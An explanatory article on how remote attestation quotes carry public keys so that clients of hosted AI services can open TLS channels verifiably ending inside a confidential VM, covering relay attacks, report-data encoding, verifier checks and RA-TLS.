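# Public keys in attestation quotes: how a client gets a secure channel to a verified AI server

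## What can attestation show, and why does it need a public key?

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party hardware-signed evidence of the software it runs. Researchers developed it in the 2000s around a security chip in PCs. Today cloud companies offer it on processors that can shield a whole virtual machine from the company hosting it, and some AI services build on it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba Cloud's confidential inference, which runs on such machines, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which pursues a similar aim with Apple's own chips. The evidence identifies software on some machine, but a client that wants to send that machine a secret also needs an encryption key that belongs to it, so designers put a public key into the evidence.

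Suppose a lawyer wants a hosted language model to summarise a confidential contract. Her computer connects to the service over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind every "https" address, so nobody on the network between her and the service can read the contract. Walther, Weinhold and Roitzsch (2022) point out in *RATLS* that a TLS user still assumes that the operator keeps its TLS keys secret and that its software does what it claims. TLS proves neither. An administrator could log every prompt, or an intruder could copy the server's memory, and the lawyer's connection would look the same. Attestation is meant to let her check these assumptions, which requires hardware that the operator cannot override.

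### Protected hardware and the quote

That hardware is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor whose memory the operator, the host operating system and the hypervisor cannot access. The hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one physical host, can normally read and write all of a virtual machine's memory and registers, as can anyone who controls the hypervisor.

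*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version removes this power. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller over an interface that the hypervisor cannot reach. The memory controller encrypts data going to the memory chips and decrypts it coming back, so a hypervisor that reads the protected memory gets ciphertext. If the hypervisor swaps memory pages or restores old ones, hardware checks raise a fault that the virtual machine can catch. The hypervisor can still pause or kill the virtual machine at any time, because SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability.

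A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX both provide confidential VMs. Intel's older SGX, which appeared in 2015, protects a smaller region, called an enclave, inside a single application. Confidential VMs suit AI services because developers can run existing software in them without splitting it into protected and unprotected parts.

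Any operator can claim to have a TEE, so the lawyer needs a way to check. The platform therefore computes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and configuration loaded into the TEE at the start. A hash function turns an input of any size into a short value of fixed length (384 bits in SEV-SNP), and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. Changing one line of the server program changes the measurement. The operator can't falsify the measurement, because the Secure Processor computes it.

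A measurement provides "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues put it. A program with a backdoor has a measurement like any other, so somebody has to know from another source which measurements belong to trustworthy software. The measurement that a checker expects for approved software is called the reference value.

The platform signs the measurement so that the lawyer can check that it arrived unaltered. In a public-key signature scheme, the holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and a signature made for one message fails the check on any other. The platform's private signing key is called the attestation key, and the statement it signs is called a quote (AMD calls it an attestation report). Besides the measurement, a quote contains the state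 of the platform, such as its firmware version, and the report data, a short field that software in the TEE can fill with any bytes.

The lawyer's computer has no prior record of this particular chip, so it relies on certificates to decide whether to accept the chip's public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder, and certificates can form a chain in which each key signs the certificate for the next. For a quote, the chain runs from the attestation key up to the hardware maker's root certificate, which is the only part of the chain the computer needs beforehand. To check a quote, the computer follows the chain to the root, verifies the signature on the quote, compares the measurement with the reference value, and checks the platform state for outdated firmware or a debugging mode that would open the TEE to inspection.

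Even after a quote passes, the lawyer still has to trust several things. Asad and colleagues list AMD's manufacturing and key management, the Secure Processor's firmware, the cryptography, and the program inside the virtual machine. The lawyer must also trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically, and in today's clouds that is typically the same company that runs the hypervisor. The design therefore assumes that this company might attack through software but won't tamper with the hardware. This is a real gain for someone who did not want to take the operator's word, but it is narrower than the phrase "protected from the operator" suggests.

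*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it in 2023 as RFC 9334. The attester produces evidence about itself; here the attester is the server with its TEE, and the evidence is the quote. The verifier appraises the evidence against a policy and produces a result. The relying party acts on that result; here the lawyer's computer uses it to decide whether to send the contract. The verifier also relies on an endorser, usually the hardware maker, to vouch for the attester's ability to produce trustworthy evidence, and on a reference value provider to publish the expected measurements.

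One machine may fill several of these roles. In RFC 9334's passport model, the server sends its quote to a verifier, gets back a signed result and sends that result to clients. In the background-check model, the client receives the quote and sends it to a verifier of its choosing. A client program can also verify the quote itself. The lawyer then doesn't depend on a third party's appraisal, but has to obtain the reference values and keep them current.

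Evidence also has to be recent. An operator could save a quote from when the server ran the approved software and present it after switching to other software. Clocks are little help because many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. Instead, the verifier usually sends a nonce, a random value that must come back inside the signed quote. A matching nonce shows that the platform signed the quote after the verifier chose the nonce. The measurement inside may be much older, since the platform took it when the virtual machine started.

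Birkholz and colleagues require that evidence be securely associated with the environment it describes, so that nobody can present a trustworthy machine's claims as those of another machine. Their document describes an architecture and doesn't specify a wire protocol, so the designers of each protocol must decide how a quote relates to the connection that carries it. Understanding what can go wrong there requires knowing how a TLS connection gets its keys.

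### Key agreement and the TLS handshake

Two computers with no shared secret can use a method called Diffie-Hellman to agree on one over a connection that others can read. Both use a public number g. The client picks a secret number x and sends X = gˣ. The server picks a secret number y and sends Y = gʸ. The client then computes Yˣ and the server computes Xʸ. Both results equal gˣʸ, so the two computers now share a value that was never sent over the connection.

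The arithmetic takes place in a finite group, for instance the remainders after division by a large prime. With the toy prime 29 and g = 2, a client with x = 5 sends 3, because 2⁵ = 32 leaves remainder 3. A server with y = 8 sends 24. The client raises 24 to the fifth power, the server raises 3 to the eighth, and both get remainder 7. With a prime this small, an eavesdropper who sees 3 and 24 could find x by trying every value, but nobody knows a feasible way to find it in the groups used in practice.

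Diffie-Hellman leaves open who sent the other number. An attacker in the middle can answer the client with a value of his own and end up sharing a secret with her, while she believes she shares it with the server. TLS deals with this by adding signatures. The current standard is Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, a revision that keeps the version number of the text it replaces. In a full handshake with a server certificate, the steps that matter here come in this order:

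1. The client sends its Diffie-Hellman value, which TLS calls a key share, and the server replies with its own. Both sides derive encryption keys from the result, and everything after the server's reply travels encrypted.
2. The server sends its certificate, in which a certificate authority states that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain name.
3. The server sends CertificateVerify, a signature over the handshake so far, made with the private key that matches the certificate. The signed material includes both key shares.
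4. Each side sends Finished, a checksum over the handshake that only someone with the freshly derived keys can compute. A match confirms that both ends hold the same keys and saw the same messages.

CertificateVerify prevents a man-in-the-middle attack. An attacker can substitute his own key share, but he cannot sign the resulting handshake without the domain's private key.

A TLS server uses two private values with very different lifetimes. The certificate's key identifies the service and stays in use across many connections. The secret behind the key share protects a single connection, and Rescorla's revision now forbids reusing a key share across connections. As Gu and colleagues note, someone who steals the certificate's key can pose as the service on new connections, but cannot use that key alone to decrypt a session between an honest client and server that used fresh key shares.

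### A valid certificate, a valid quote and a proxy

Now suppose the lawyer's client software requires both a valid certificate for the service's domain and a valid quote from a TEE running the approved software. The operator has placed a proxy between her and the TEE. The proxy is an ordinary server that accepts connections and forwards their contents, and it holds the private key for the domain's certificate. Many websites use a similar setup, ending TLS at a machine in front of the one that processes the requests.

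The client opens a TLS connection, and the proxy answers with its own key share, the domain's certificate and a correct CertificateVerify. The client then sends a nonce and asks for a quote. The proxy has no TEE, so it cannot produce a quote itself. Instead, it opens a separate connection to the real TEE, forwards the nonce, receives a genuine quote and passes it to the client, whose checks all succeed.

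| Check by the client | Result | Machine to which the result applies |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain and domain name | Pass | Proxy |
| CertificateVerify and Finished | Pass | Proxy |
| Signature chain of the quote | Pass | TEE |
| Measurement against reference value | Pass | TEE |
| Nonce in the quote | Pass | TEE |

The client sends the contract. The proxy decrypts it with the keys of its session with the client, keeps a copy, then encrypts it again for its session with the TEE and forwards it. The model writes a summary, which the proxy passes back. The lawyer receives the right answer from the right model, so nothing looks wrong to her. The software inside the TEE doesn't detect a problem either, because the proxy connects like any other client. Since the proxy holds the keys to both sessions, it could also alter the summary on the way.

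Gu and colleagues call this outcome an endpoint-substitution relay and define the attacker's success as three events together:

Win = Accept(client) ∧ Send(client, p) ∧ Recover(attacker, p)

An attack succeeds when the client accepts the receiver and sends the secret prompt p, and the attacker recovers p outside the service's authorised output. The attacker could be the operator or someone else. Gu and colleagues have in mind anyone who gains control of the service's credentials and routing without touching the production TEE, such as an intruder in the network team's accounts.

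The obvious ways to tighten the check do not help. A fresh nonce only shows that the quote is new, which it is. A stricter list of reference values changes nothing, because the TEE really does run the approved software. Asking for the quote inside the encrypted connection fails too, because that connection ends at the proxy, which reads the request and relays it like any other. The certificate shows that the client's connection ends at a holder of the domain's key, and the quote shows that a genuine TEE running approved software answered just now. Even with both, the client cannot tell whether they concern the same machine.

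### From the TPM to Intel SGX

The problem is older than confidential VMs. *Linking Remote Attestation to Secure Tunnel Endpoints* (Goldman, Perez and Sailer, 2006), a paper from IBM, described it for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip on which early attestation relied. A TPM does not encrypt the computer's memory. It has registers that software can change only by extending them, which replaces the old value with a hash of that value and the latest measurement. While the computer starts, each layer of software measures the next, adds the event to a log and extends a register. The TPM signs the registers with a key that never leaves the chip. Because the registers depend on every logged event in order, the signature in effect covers the whole log.

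Under the heading "No Link", Goldman and colleagues describe a compromised server that proves its identity correctly over SSL, the predecessor of TLS, but relays the attestation request to a healthy machine. They observed that the client cannot detect this even when attestation runs inside the SSL tunnel. They proposed also measuring the server's SSL public key or certificate, so that it goes into the log and the TPM's signature covers it. The client can then detect a relayed quote because it lists the healthy machine's SSL key, which differs from the compromised server's key in the handshake.

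Stumpf, Tafreschi and colleagues reached the same diagnosis later that year in *A Robust Integrity Reporting Protocol for Remote Attestation* (2006). They called the result a masquerading attack and said it arises because attestation provides no way to set up a secure channel.

Goldman and colleagues proposed an additional certificate that ties the domain name to the TPM's attestation key. They argued that this makes a stolen SSL key useless, because a thief without access to the TPM cannot sign a quote. But the thief could get a genuine quote without forging one, by forwarding the client's request to the real server. That quote's log lists the key he stole, so the comparison would pass. Gu and colleagues describe this attack on designs that bind the quote to a reusable TLS key.

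The other step has lasted better. Once the TPM's signature covers the SSL key, a certificate authority's signature on that key adds nothing, so the server can sign its own certificate and change keys freely. Intel adopted self-signed certificates of this kind for RA-TLS in 2018.

For virtual machines, the 2006 design relied on a privileged partition beside the hypervisor to create certificates for the guests and record them in the TPM's log. Guests could not do this themselves, and the client had to trust the hypervisor. That arrangement would defeat the purpose of a TEE, which treats the hypervisor as an adversary. The software inside the TEE has to supply its own key and get it into the quote without the host's help.

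Intel's development kit for SGX came with a key exchange for this. *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (Knauth, Steiner and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a modified form of Sigma, an authenticated Diffie-Hellman protocol. The remote party sends a nonce. The application puts its response and a temporary key into a small document called a manifest, and a hash of the manifest goes into the enclave's report. A dedicated enclave checks the report and signs it, which makes it a quote. Because the signature covers the hash, an attacker cannot swap in a different temporary key.

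At the end, both sides hold the same secret. TUM's *remote attestation*, a set of lecture slides, shows this computation in code. The remote party takes one coordinate of the Diffie-Hellman result, runs it through a keyed checksum to get a key, and derives another key from it. The enclave's side checks the remote party's signature and then returns the quote. In Intel's sample program, the roles are reversed from the lawyer's case. The enclave is on the client's computer, and a service provider uses the shared key to encrypt secrets for it.

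The SGX exchange had the link that the first TPM protocols lacked, but it produced only a shared secret. To turn that secret into a channel, developers still had to decide how to divide the data into records, how to encrypt and number them, and what to do when one arrived altered or out of order. Knauth and colleagues thought it possible for each application to build all this again, but wasteful because TLS already provides it, and unwise because researchers were still finding subtle flaws in TLS after more than twenty years of work on it. They wanted an ordinary TLS connection whose server end was demonstrably inside the enclave.

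Software in the TEE solves this by generating a key pair and keeping the private key in protected memory. The quote then authenticates the public key by including the key's hash in the report data, so a client can check the software and learn which key to use for it in one step.

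## How is a public key put into a quote, and how is it checked?

The hardware signs the report data without interpreting it, so the field's meaning depends on a convention between the software that fills it and the client that reads it. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe one such convention for Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties run a joint computation inside a confidential VM. The server program in the VM makes a new key pair and requests a new quote for every connection:

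1. The client picks a random 64-byte nonce and sends it with its first message.
2. The server program generates a key pair on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, and keeps the private key in the VM's protected memory.
3. It encodes the public key as a string of bytes.
4. It appends the nonce and hashes the whole with a function called SHA3-512.
5. It requests a quote from the platform, with the digest as report data.
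6. It sends the client the public key and the quote, packed into one certificate.

The client then repeats the encoding and hashing with the key it received and the nonce it chose. If the result equals the report data, the quote belongs to that key and is no older than the nonce.

The hash is there because of the field's size. A P-256 public key is a point on the curve with two coordinates of 32 bytes each. Cocos AI encodes it in DER, a binary format in which every item starts with its type and length:

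| Part of the encoded key | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Outer header | 2 |
| Identifiers of the key type and the curve | 21 |
| Header of the string that holds the point | 3 |
| Marker for an uncompressed point | 1 |
| Two coordinates | 64 |
| Total | 91 |

The encoded key is 27 bytes too long for the field, and adding the nonce brings the input to 155 bytes. SHA3-512 reduces this to 64 bytes, which fill the field exactly. The older SHA-512 also produces 64 bytes but is a different function, so the convention must specify which one to use. SHA-256 produces only 32 bytes, so a convention that uses it must also specify what goes into the other half of the field.

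The two bare coordinates would fit in the report data without hashing. Intel's specification of the software libraries for TDX quotes (Intel, 2023) says that report data may contain a public key itself. But including the key directly leaves no room for a nonce, and larger keys don't fit. A public key for ML-KEM-768, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, takes 1,184 bytes.

### One digest or two halves

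Designers who want both a key and a nonce in the field have two common layouts, where K is the encoded key, N is the nonce and ‖ means joining two strings:

- Single digest: report data = SHA-512(K ‖ N)
- Two halves: report data = SHA-256(K) ‖ N, with a nonce of 32 bytes

If the key's hash has its own half of the field, anyone who has the quote can read it directly. An auditor who collects quotes from a thousand sessions can then check whether the server presented the same key to everyone. If the key and nonce are hashed together into a single digest, the auditor needs the nonce of every session to learn anything about the key.

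Besides the key and the nonce, the server can also commit to a second key or a configuration file with the same single digest. Asad and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which the software writes its claims into a document, puts the document's hash into the report data, and sends the document with the quote.

Neither layout has a practical advantage against forgery, so the choice depends on who has to read the field later. An attacker who wanted to pass off their own key under an existing quote would need a second input with the same hash. The best general method of finding one takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts for SHA-256 and 2⁵¹² for SHA-512, and nobody can carry out either.

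### Encoding and purpose

Joining two strings erases the boundary between them. The key "AB" with the nonce "C" gives the same hash input as the key "A" with the nonce "BC", so one digest could match two different keys. Cocos AI avoids this because its DER-encoded key contains its own length and its nonce is always 64 bytes. A designer who allows raw keys and nonces of any length has to prefix each part with its length.

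A key can also have more than one encoding. DER allows only one way to write a given structure, but the structure can hold a P-256 point in compressed form, with one coordinate and a marker for the other, which shortens the encoded key from 91 bytes to 59. If the server hashes the long form and the client hashes the short one, the client rejects a valid quote. The simplest fix is for the client to hash the exact bytes it received and read the key from those same bytes. The encoding should also identify the key type, because 32 unlabeled bytes could be an encryption key under one scheme or a signing key under another.

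Even a key of known type can serve several purposes. A server might hold one signing key for TLS and another for signing the model's outputs. If it hashes both in the same way, an attacker who gets hold of the output key could present its quote in a TLS handshake. Cryptographers prevent this by starting the hash input with a purpose label L, a fixed text such as "example service, TLS key, version 1". With the lengths included, the digest becomes

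D = SHA-512(len(L) ‖ L ‖ len(K) ‖ K ‖ len(N) ‖ N)

The label gives no protection if another program in the same VM copies a caller's bytes into the field unhashed. This could easily happen because both Intel and Asad and colleagues list a bare nonce as an ordinary use of report data. Suppose the VM that runs the lawyer's model server also runs a status service, which accepts any 64-byte nonce and returns a quote containing it. An attacker in the middle generates a key pair on his own machine. He takes the nonce from the lawyer's client, computes D with the correct label and his own public key, and submits D to the status service as a nonce. He gets back a genuine quote with the approved measurement and report data that matches his key. To prevent this, every program in the VM must hash a caller's bytes together with its own label before putting them in the field.

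### How the platform signs the field

On AMD SEV-SNP, the program hands its 64 bytes to the operating system inside the VM. The operating system sends them to the AMD Secure Processor over an encrypted channel, so the hypervisor in between cannot read or change the request. The Secure Processor puts the measurement and the 64 bytes into a report of about one kilobyte and signs it.

The signing key is normally the VCEK (Versioned Chip Endorsement Key). It depends on secrets fused into the chip during manufacture and on the firmware version, so each chip has a different VCEK for each version. An intermediate AMD key for the processor family, the ASK, signs the VCEK's certificate, and AMD's root key, the ARK, signs the ASK's certificate. Because a VCEK identifies one physical chip, some cloud companies sign instead with the VLEK, a key that AMD issues to the company.

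In Intel TDX, the processor and an SGX enclave split the work of producing a quote. The program passes its 64 bytes to the TDX module, a layer of Intel software that isolates confidential VMs from the hypervisor. The module adds the VM's measurements, and a processor instruction adds the module's own. The result is a TD report (a TD, or trust domain, is Intel's name for a confidential VM). The processor protects this report with a keyed checksum that only hardware and enclaves on the same machine can verify, so a distant client cannot use it yet.

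The TD report then goes from the VM to the quoting enclave, which runs in a service that the platform's owner provides. The owner's machine forwards the report, so it can read the report data or refuse to pass the report on, but any change would make the checksum invalid. The enclave verifies the checksum and signs the report with its attestation key, which turns the report into a quote. Intel warns that the mechanism protects only the integrity of the report data, so a program must not put a secret there, but it can safely include the hash of a public key.

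The quoting enclave generates its own attestation key, so that key must be certified too. Like the server program, the quoting enclave puts the hash of its public key into an SGX report. A second Intel enclave checks the report and signs it with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which a certificate authority at Intel certifies. The client therefore relies on the code of both the quoting enclave and the server program to keep their private keys secret, and a verifier has to check the measurements of both.

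### The verifier's checks

In pseudocode, a client that has received a quote, its certificates and an encoded public key K performs these checks before it sends anything confidential:

```
verify(quote, certificates, K, N, connection, policy):

    require certificates chain to policy.pinned_root
    require no certificate is on the maker's revocation list
    require quote.signature is valid under that chain
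    require quote.security_version >= policy.minimum_version
    require quote.debug_flag == 0
    require quote.measurement is in policy.reference_values

    expected = SHA-512(len(L) ‖ L ‖ len(K) ‖ K ‖ len(N) ‖ N)
    require length(quote.report_data) == 64
    require quote.report_data == expected

    require peer on connection proves it holds the private key of K

    accept K
```

A root certificate is "pinned" when the client program contains its own copy. Asad and colleagues point out that a client that downloads AMD's root certificate each time, with no stored copy to compare it to, might accept a fake root from an attacker in the network. The attacker could then sign the rest of the chain.

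The minimum security version excludes firmware with known vulnerabilities, but a strict minimum can also exclude servers run by honest operators. When Intel publishes a new required version, operators need time to install it, and Intel's library reports their platforms as out of date until they do. Intel lets the verifier choose a grace period during which it still accepts these platforms. During that period the client relies on machines with known vulnerabilities, so the lawyer's software might reasonably allow a shorter grace period than a service that handles weather data.

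To check the report data, the client must take N from its own memory and K from the connection it is about to use. If it took both from a message that came with the quote, an attacker could replay an old quote with the old values, and the digests would match.

The proof of possession is necessary because anyone who has connected to the server can copy its quote and public key and send them to somebody else. In TLS, the server proves that it holds the private key by signing the handshake in its CertificateVerify message. A client that encrypts its message directly to K doesn't need this signature, because only a holder of the private key can decrypt the message.

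Software libraries perform many of these checks, but typically not all of them. Intel's library follows the certificates to the root, consults the revocation lists, checks the quoting enclave and evaluates the platform's version. It does not check the contents of the quote, so the application itself has to check the measurement, the debug flags and the report data. For AMD, the open-source library *go sev guest* has one function that checks certificates and signatures, and another that compares fields with values the application supplies. The application can give an exact value for the report data or skip that comparison.

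If a client skips that comparison, nothing connects the quote to the key. Cocos AI published a security advisory about such a case on 16 August 2026. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cocos AI's client could accept evidence from AMD machines in which the report data was nil, empty or missing. Muhammad Usama Sardar and Songbo Bu found the flaw, which the advisory rates 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the common scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities.

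An attacker who can exploit such a flaw generates his own key pair, attaches evidence that the client will accept without report data, and completes the handshake with his own private key. He doesn't have to steal a key from the TEE, and the signature chain and measurement can both be genuine.

The design that Miladinovic and colleagues describe does include the comparison, so the fault lay in the implementation. Cocos AI's certificates are self-signed or come from a private authority, so its client switches off the TLS library's usual certificate check and relies on its own code. The developers acknowledge that any bug in this code would leave the connection completely unverified. They planned tests with malformed nonces, expired reports and tampered certificates. The tests should also include genuine quotes whose report data is absent, all zeros, too short or made for another key, and the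 client should reject every one.

### From a valid quote to a private endpoint

When all the checks pass, the lawyer's client wants to conclude that its connection ends inside the approved software. The conclusion depends on five separate findings:

| Finding | Basis | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine platform signed the quote | Signature chain | Nobody has stolen an attestation key or one of the maker's signing keys |
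| Software in a TEE launched with this measurement chose the report data | The platform accepts these bytes only from inside the TEE | The firmware works as specified, and nobody has taken over the software since launch |
| The report data stands for this key, purpose and nonce | Recomputed digest | Nobody can find another input with the same digest |
| The private key exists only inside the TEE | Inspection of the software | The inspected code is the measured code, its random numbers are unpredictable, and the TEE doesn't leak |
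| The peer holds the private key | Handshake signature | Nobody can forge the signature |

The last two findings together show that the connection ends inside the TEE, because the peer has a key that exists nowhere else. Asad and colleagues give a shorter argument, in which a verifier can conclude that the session ends inside the attested VM if it finds the hash of the TLS key in the report data. This holds only if the software generates the key pair itself and keeps the private key to itself, as they describe.

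A valid quote doesn't show how the key was generated or that only one party holds it, as Sardar and colleagues note of SEV-SNP. Suppose a server program reads its key pair from a file supplied by the operator. The program hashes the public key and requests a quote, and the client's checks all succeed. But the operator has a copy of the private key and can answer the client from an ordinary machine. If the file isn't part of the measured configuration, the measurement will be the same whether or not the operator kept a copy.

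Someone who inspects the software must therefore check everything it does with the private key. The program has to generate the key after launch, because anyone who handles the VM's image before launch can read a key stored in it. No function may write the key to a log, a backup or a crash dump. When memory runs short, the operating system must not move memory holding the key to an unencrypted disk, a precaution that Miladinovic and colleagues plan to take. The client relies on whoever approved the reference value to have made these checks, and on a build process that ties the approved code to the measurement.

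A program may keep its key secret and still choose one that an attacker can guess. Sardar and colleagues give the example of CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors. Certain forms of RDSEED, an instruction that supplies random values, could return values that were not random enough while reporting success. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, has a build option that lets it start its random number generator with values from this instruction. The flaw could therefore weaken a TLS key, though Sardar and colleagues do not claim that it compromised any particular attested server. Two VMs that start from copies of the same generator state could also produce the same key.

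### Which program filled the field?

The second finding in the table refers to "software in a TEE". In a confidential VM, that includes the operating system as well as the model server, and possibly a log collector, a monitoring agent and a remote login service. Each of these might be able to request a quote.

On Linux, the request is a data structure defined in a file by Singh (2021) of AMD. It contains 64 bytes chosen by the caller, a number for a privilege level, and 28 bytes that must be zero. None of these fields identifies the calling program. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes the interface as a set of calls that software in the VM uses to query the SEV firmware. Any process that the operating system allows to use the device, typically any process with administrator rights, can make such a call. The Secure Processor then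 signs on behalf of the whole VM.

An SEV-SNP report shows the privilege level of the software that requested it. Each VM has four levels, and level 0 is the most privileged. Some VMs run a small service module at level 0 and the operating system at level 2. Each level has its own key for communicating with the Secure Processor. The module erases the level 0 key from shared memory after start-up, so the operating system cannot obtain a report marked with level 0. A verifier that expects a report from the module should therefore also check the level. But the level does not distinguish the model server's reports from the log collector's, because both programs run under the operating system.

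An operator can exploit this if part of the VM's software is outside the measurement. In a typical SEV-SNP launch, the measurement covers the virtual firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial file system in memory, the kernel's start-up options and the initial processor state. It does not cover programs that the VM later loads from a disk or downloads. Suppose the log collector is on such a disk, and the operator controls the disk. He replaces the log collector with a program that requests a quote over the digest of his own public key and the lawyer's nonce. The Secure Processor signs the quote, which shows the approved measurement because nothing measured has changed. The client then accepts the operator's key, even though the real model server kept its private key secret.

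The measurement must therefore cover every program that could request a quote. One way is to extend it from the kernel to the disk. A hash tree combines the hashes of all blocks on a read-only disk into a single root hash, and the developers put this root hash into the measured start-up options. The kernel then checks each block against the root hash when reading it, so a changed log collector fails to load.

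TDX also provides four registers for measurements taken after launch. By convention, the virtual firmware fills two of them, and the operating system and later software fill the other two. A client that checks only the launch measurement misses what these registers record, so the verifier also needs reference values for them. Intel advises verifiers to get these values from the firmware and operating system suppliers and from the workload owner.

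When the set of programs changes too often for a fixed image, Linux can record the hash of each program before running it and extend a virtual TPM with each entry. A verifier can then see which programs have run, but still not which of them filled the report data. The record might also not include the server's key. To link the key to the record, software in the VM can put the nonce, the start-up options, the public keys and the list of programs into one document and use its hash as report data. The verifier recomputes the hash and checks the list. It still has to trust every listed program that could have reached the device, because any of them could have assembled a false document.

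A smaller VM makes this easier. If the image contains no login shell or general monitoring agent, and the operating system lets only the model server use the device, there is less code to inspect. Measuring all of that code does not rule out mistakes in the approved programs. As Asad and colleagues point out, an attacker who exploits the VM before it requests a quote could make the VM commit to a key he controls. The quote would then contain the correct measurement, and the attacker could pass the proof of possession with his own private key.

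## How does a TLS handshake carry the quote?

The server has to request a quote from its hardware, and the client has to receive it before sending anything confidential. Niemi (2024), an engineer at Huawei, sorts the existing protocols by when this happens, in a tutorial also titled *TLS and TEEs*:

- Before the handshake: the server requests a quote for its TLS key once, typically at start-up, and presents the same quote on every connection.
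- During the handshake: the server reads the client's nonce from the opening message, requests a quote that covers it, and sends the quote along with its certificate.
- After the handshake: client and server complete an ordinary TLS handshake and then exchange the quote over the encrypted connection, which allows other ways of tying the two together.

When a server makes its quote determines how recent the quote is and how long the client waits for it, but not which part of the handshake carries it. Intel's 2018 protocol RA-TLS and the first design of Cocos AI both put the quote in the server's certificate. An RA-TLS server makes its quote at start-up, while a Cocos AI server made a new one for every connection.

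### RA-TLS

Knauth and colleagues wanted to attest a server without changing the TLS protocol or the libraries that implement it. They used a feature of X.509, the certificate format of TLS. An X.509 certificate contains a name, a public key, a validity period and a signature. It can also contain extensions, each with a number that identifies its type, and anyone can define a new type. When an enclave starts, the server program inside it takes these steps:

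1. It generates a key pair and keeps the private key in enclave memory.
2. It obtains a quote with a hash of the public key in the report data.
3. It collects whatever else a client needs to check the quote.
4. It creates a certificate for the public key, adds all this evidence as extensions, and signs the certificate with the new private key.
5. It tells the TLS library to present this certificate to every client.

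The program doesn't store the private key on disk, so the operator has no key file to copy or restore. Generating a new key at the next start takes little compute.

The report data contains a hash of the key, not the whole certificate, because the quote goes inside the certificate. A hash of the whole certificate would have to cover the quote that contains that same hash. BlindLlama, a hosted language model described in Mithril Security's *attested tls*, hashes the whole certificate instead. This works because its server sends the TPM quote in a separate file, but each new certificate then needs a new quote even if the key stays the same.

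On the client's side, all the TLS libraries that Knauth and colleagues examined let an application register its own function for checking certificates. During the handshake, the library passes the server's certificate to this function, which extracts the evidence and checks its signatures and the hash of the public key. The library then continues or aborts the handshake depending on what the function returns. If it continues, the CertificateVerify message proves that the server holds the private key, as in any other handshake.

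The TLS library therefore handles a normal handshake with an unusually large certificate. Knauth and colleagues built prototypes for OpenSSL, wolfSSL and mbedTLS without modifying any of them. They chose not to carry the evidence in a new TLS extension because they expected that to require invasive changes to every library.

In the sample client, the checking function only establishes that the evidence is genuine. After the handshake, the application reads the measurement and must itself compare it with the reference value. If a programmer forgets this comparison, the client accepts any genuine SGX enclave, including one running software written by an attacker.

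A client that doesn't support attestation will usually reject an RA-TLS certificate because no authority it trusts has signed it. The server can ensure rejection by marking the attestation extensions as critical, since a client must abort the handshake if it doesn't recognise a critical extension. Cocoon's *RA-TLS (Remote Attestation over TLS)* explains that Cocoon, a network that runs AI models in TDX virtual machines, marks its extensions as critical for this reason.

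### Evidence that Intel checks and evidence that anyone can check

The contents of the extensions depend on how the platform signs its quotes. Intel first designed SGX for personal computers, whose owners might not want every service to recognise their machine. Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) scheme therefore gave each platform a private key belonging to a group. A signature showed that a member of the group had made it, but not which one.

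Intel didn't publish the group's public keys, so only its own attestation service could check the quotes. At start-up, an RA-TLS server sent its quote to this service and got back a signed report with Intel's verdict and a copy of the quoted data. The server put the report, its signature and the certificate of the signing key into its own certificate. A client needed only Intel's root certificate in advance and never had to contact Intel. RFC 9334 calls this the passport model.

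Like the TDX quotes described earlier, the alternative uses ECDSA, a common signature scheme that doesn't group signers. Anyone with the certificates can check such a quote, and Intel takes no part in individual attestations. The server's certificate has to include much more, though: the quote, Intel's signed list of current firmware versions, the platform's certificate, the revocation lists, the identity of the current quoting enclave and several signing chains.

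| Certificate | Approximate size in bytes |
|---|---|
| Typical website | 1,100 |
| RA-TLS with EPID evidence | 6,200 |
| RA-TLS with ECDSA evidence | At least 11,000 |

Some TLS implementations reserve a fixed amount of memory for a certificate and fail on one this large. Knauth and colleagues suggest compressing the evidence, which can roughly halve the certificate's size. A client could also get the parts of the evidence that change slowly from elsewhere and cache them.

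Clients also have a security reason to fetch the revocation lists themselves. An attacker who has broken a platform could attach an old list from before Intel revoked that platform. A client that fetches the list itself isn't fooled, unless it runs in an enclave without a trustworthy clock and can't tell how old the list is.

### How old is the quote?

An RA-TLS server presents one quote to many clients, so the quote cannot contain a nonce from any of them. If the lawyer's server started three weeks ago, her client receives a three-week-old quote. The client can still tell that a holder of the attested key is online now, because the CertificateVerify signature covers a random value that the client sent a moment earlier. If the private key has never left the enclave, the enclave must still be running.

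The age of the quote matters if the key has leaked, because an attacker who has the key can keep using the same quote for as long as clients accept it. The certificate's expiry date doesn't prevent this, because the certificate is self-signed. The attacker can create a new one with a later date, insert the old quote and sign it with the stolen key.

With EPID, Intel's report has a time stamp, so a client can refuse reports older than, say, a day. An ECDSA quote comes with time-stamped firmware and revocation lists, but these are public, so the thief can replace them with current ones.

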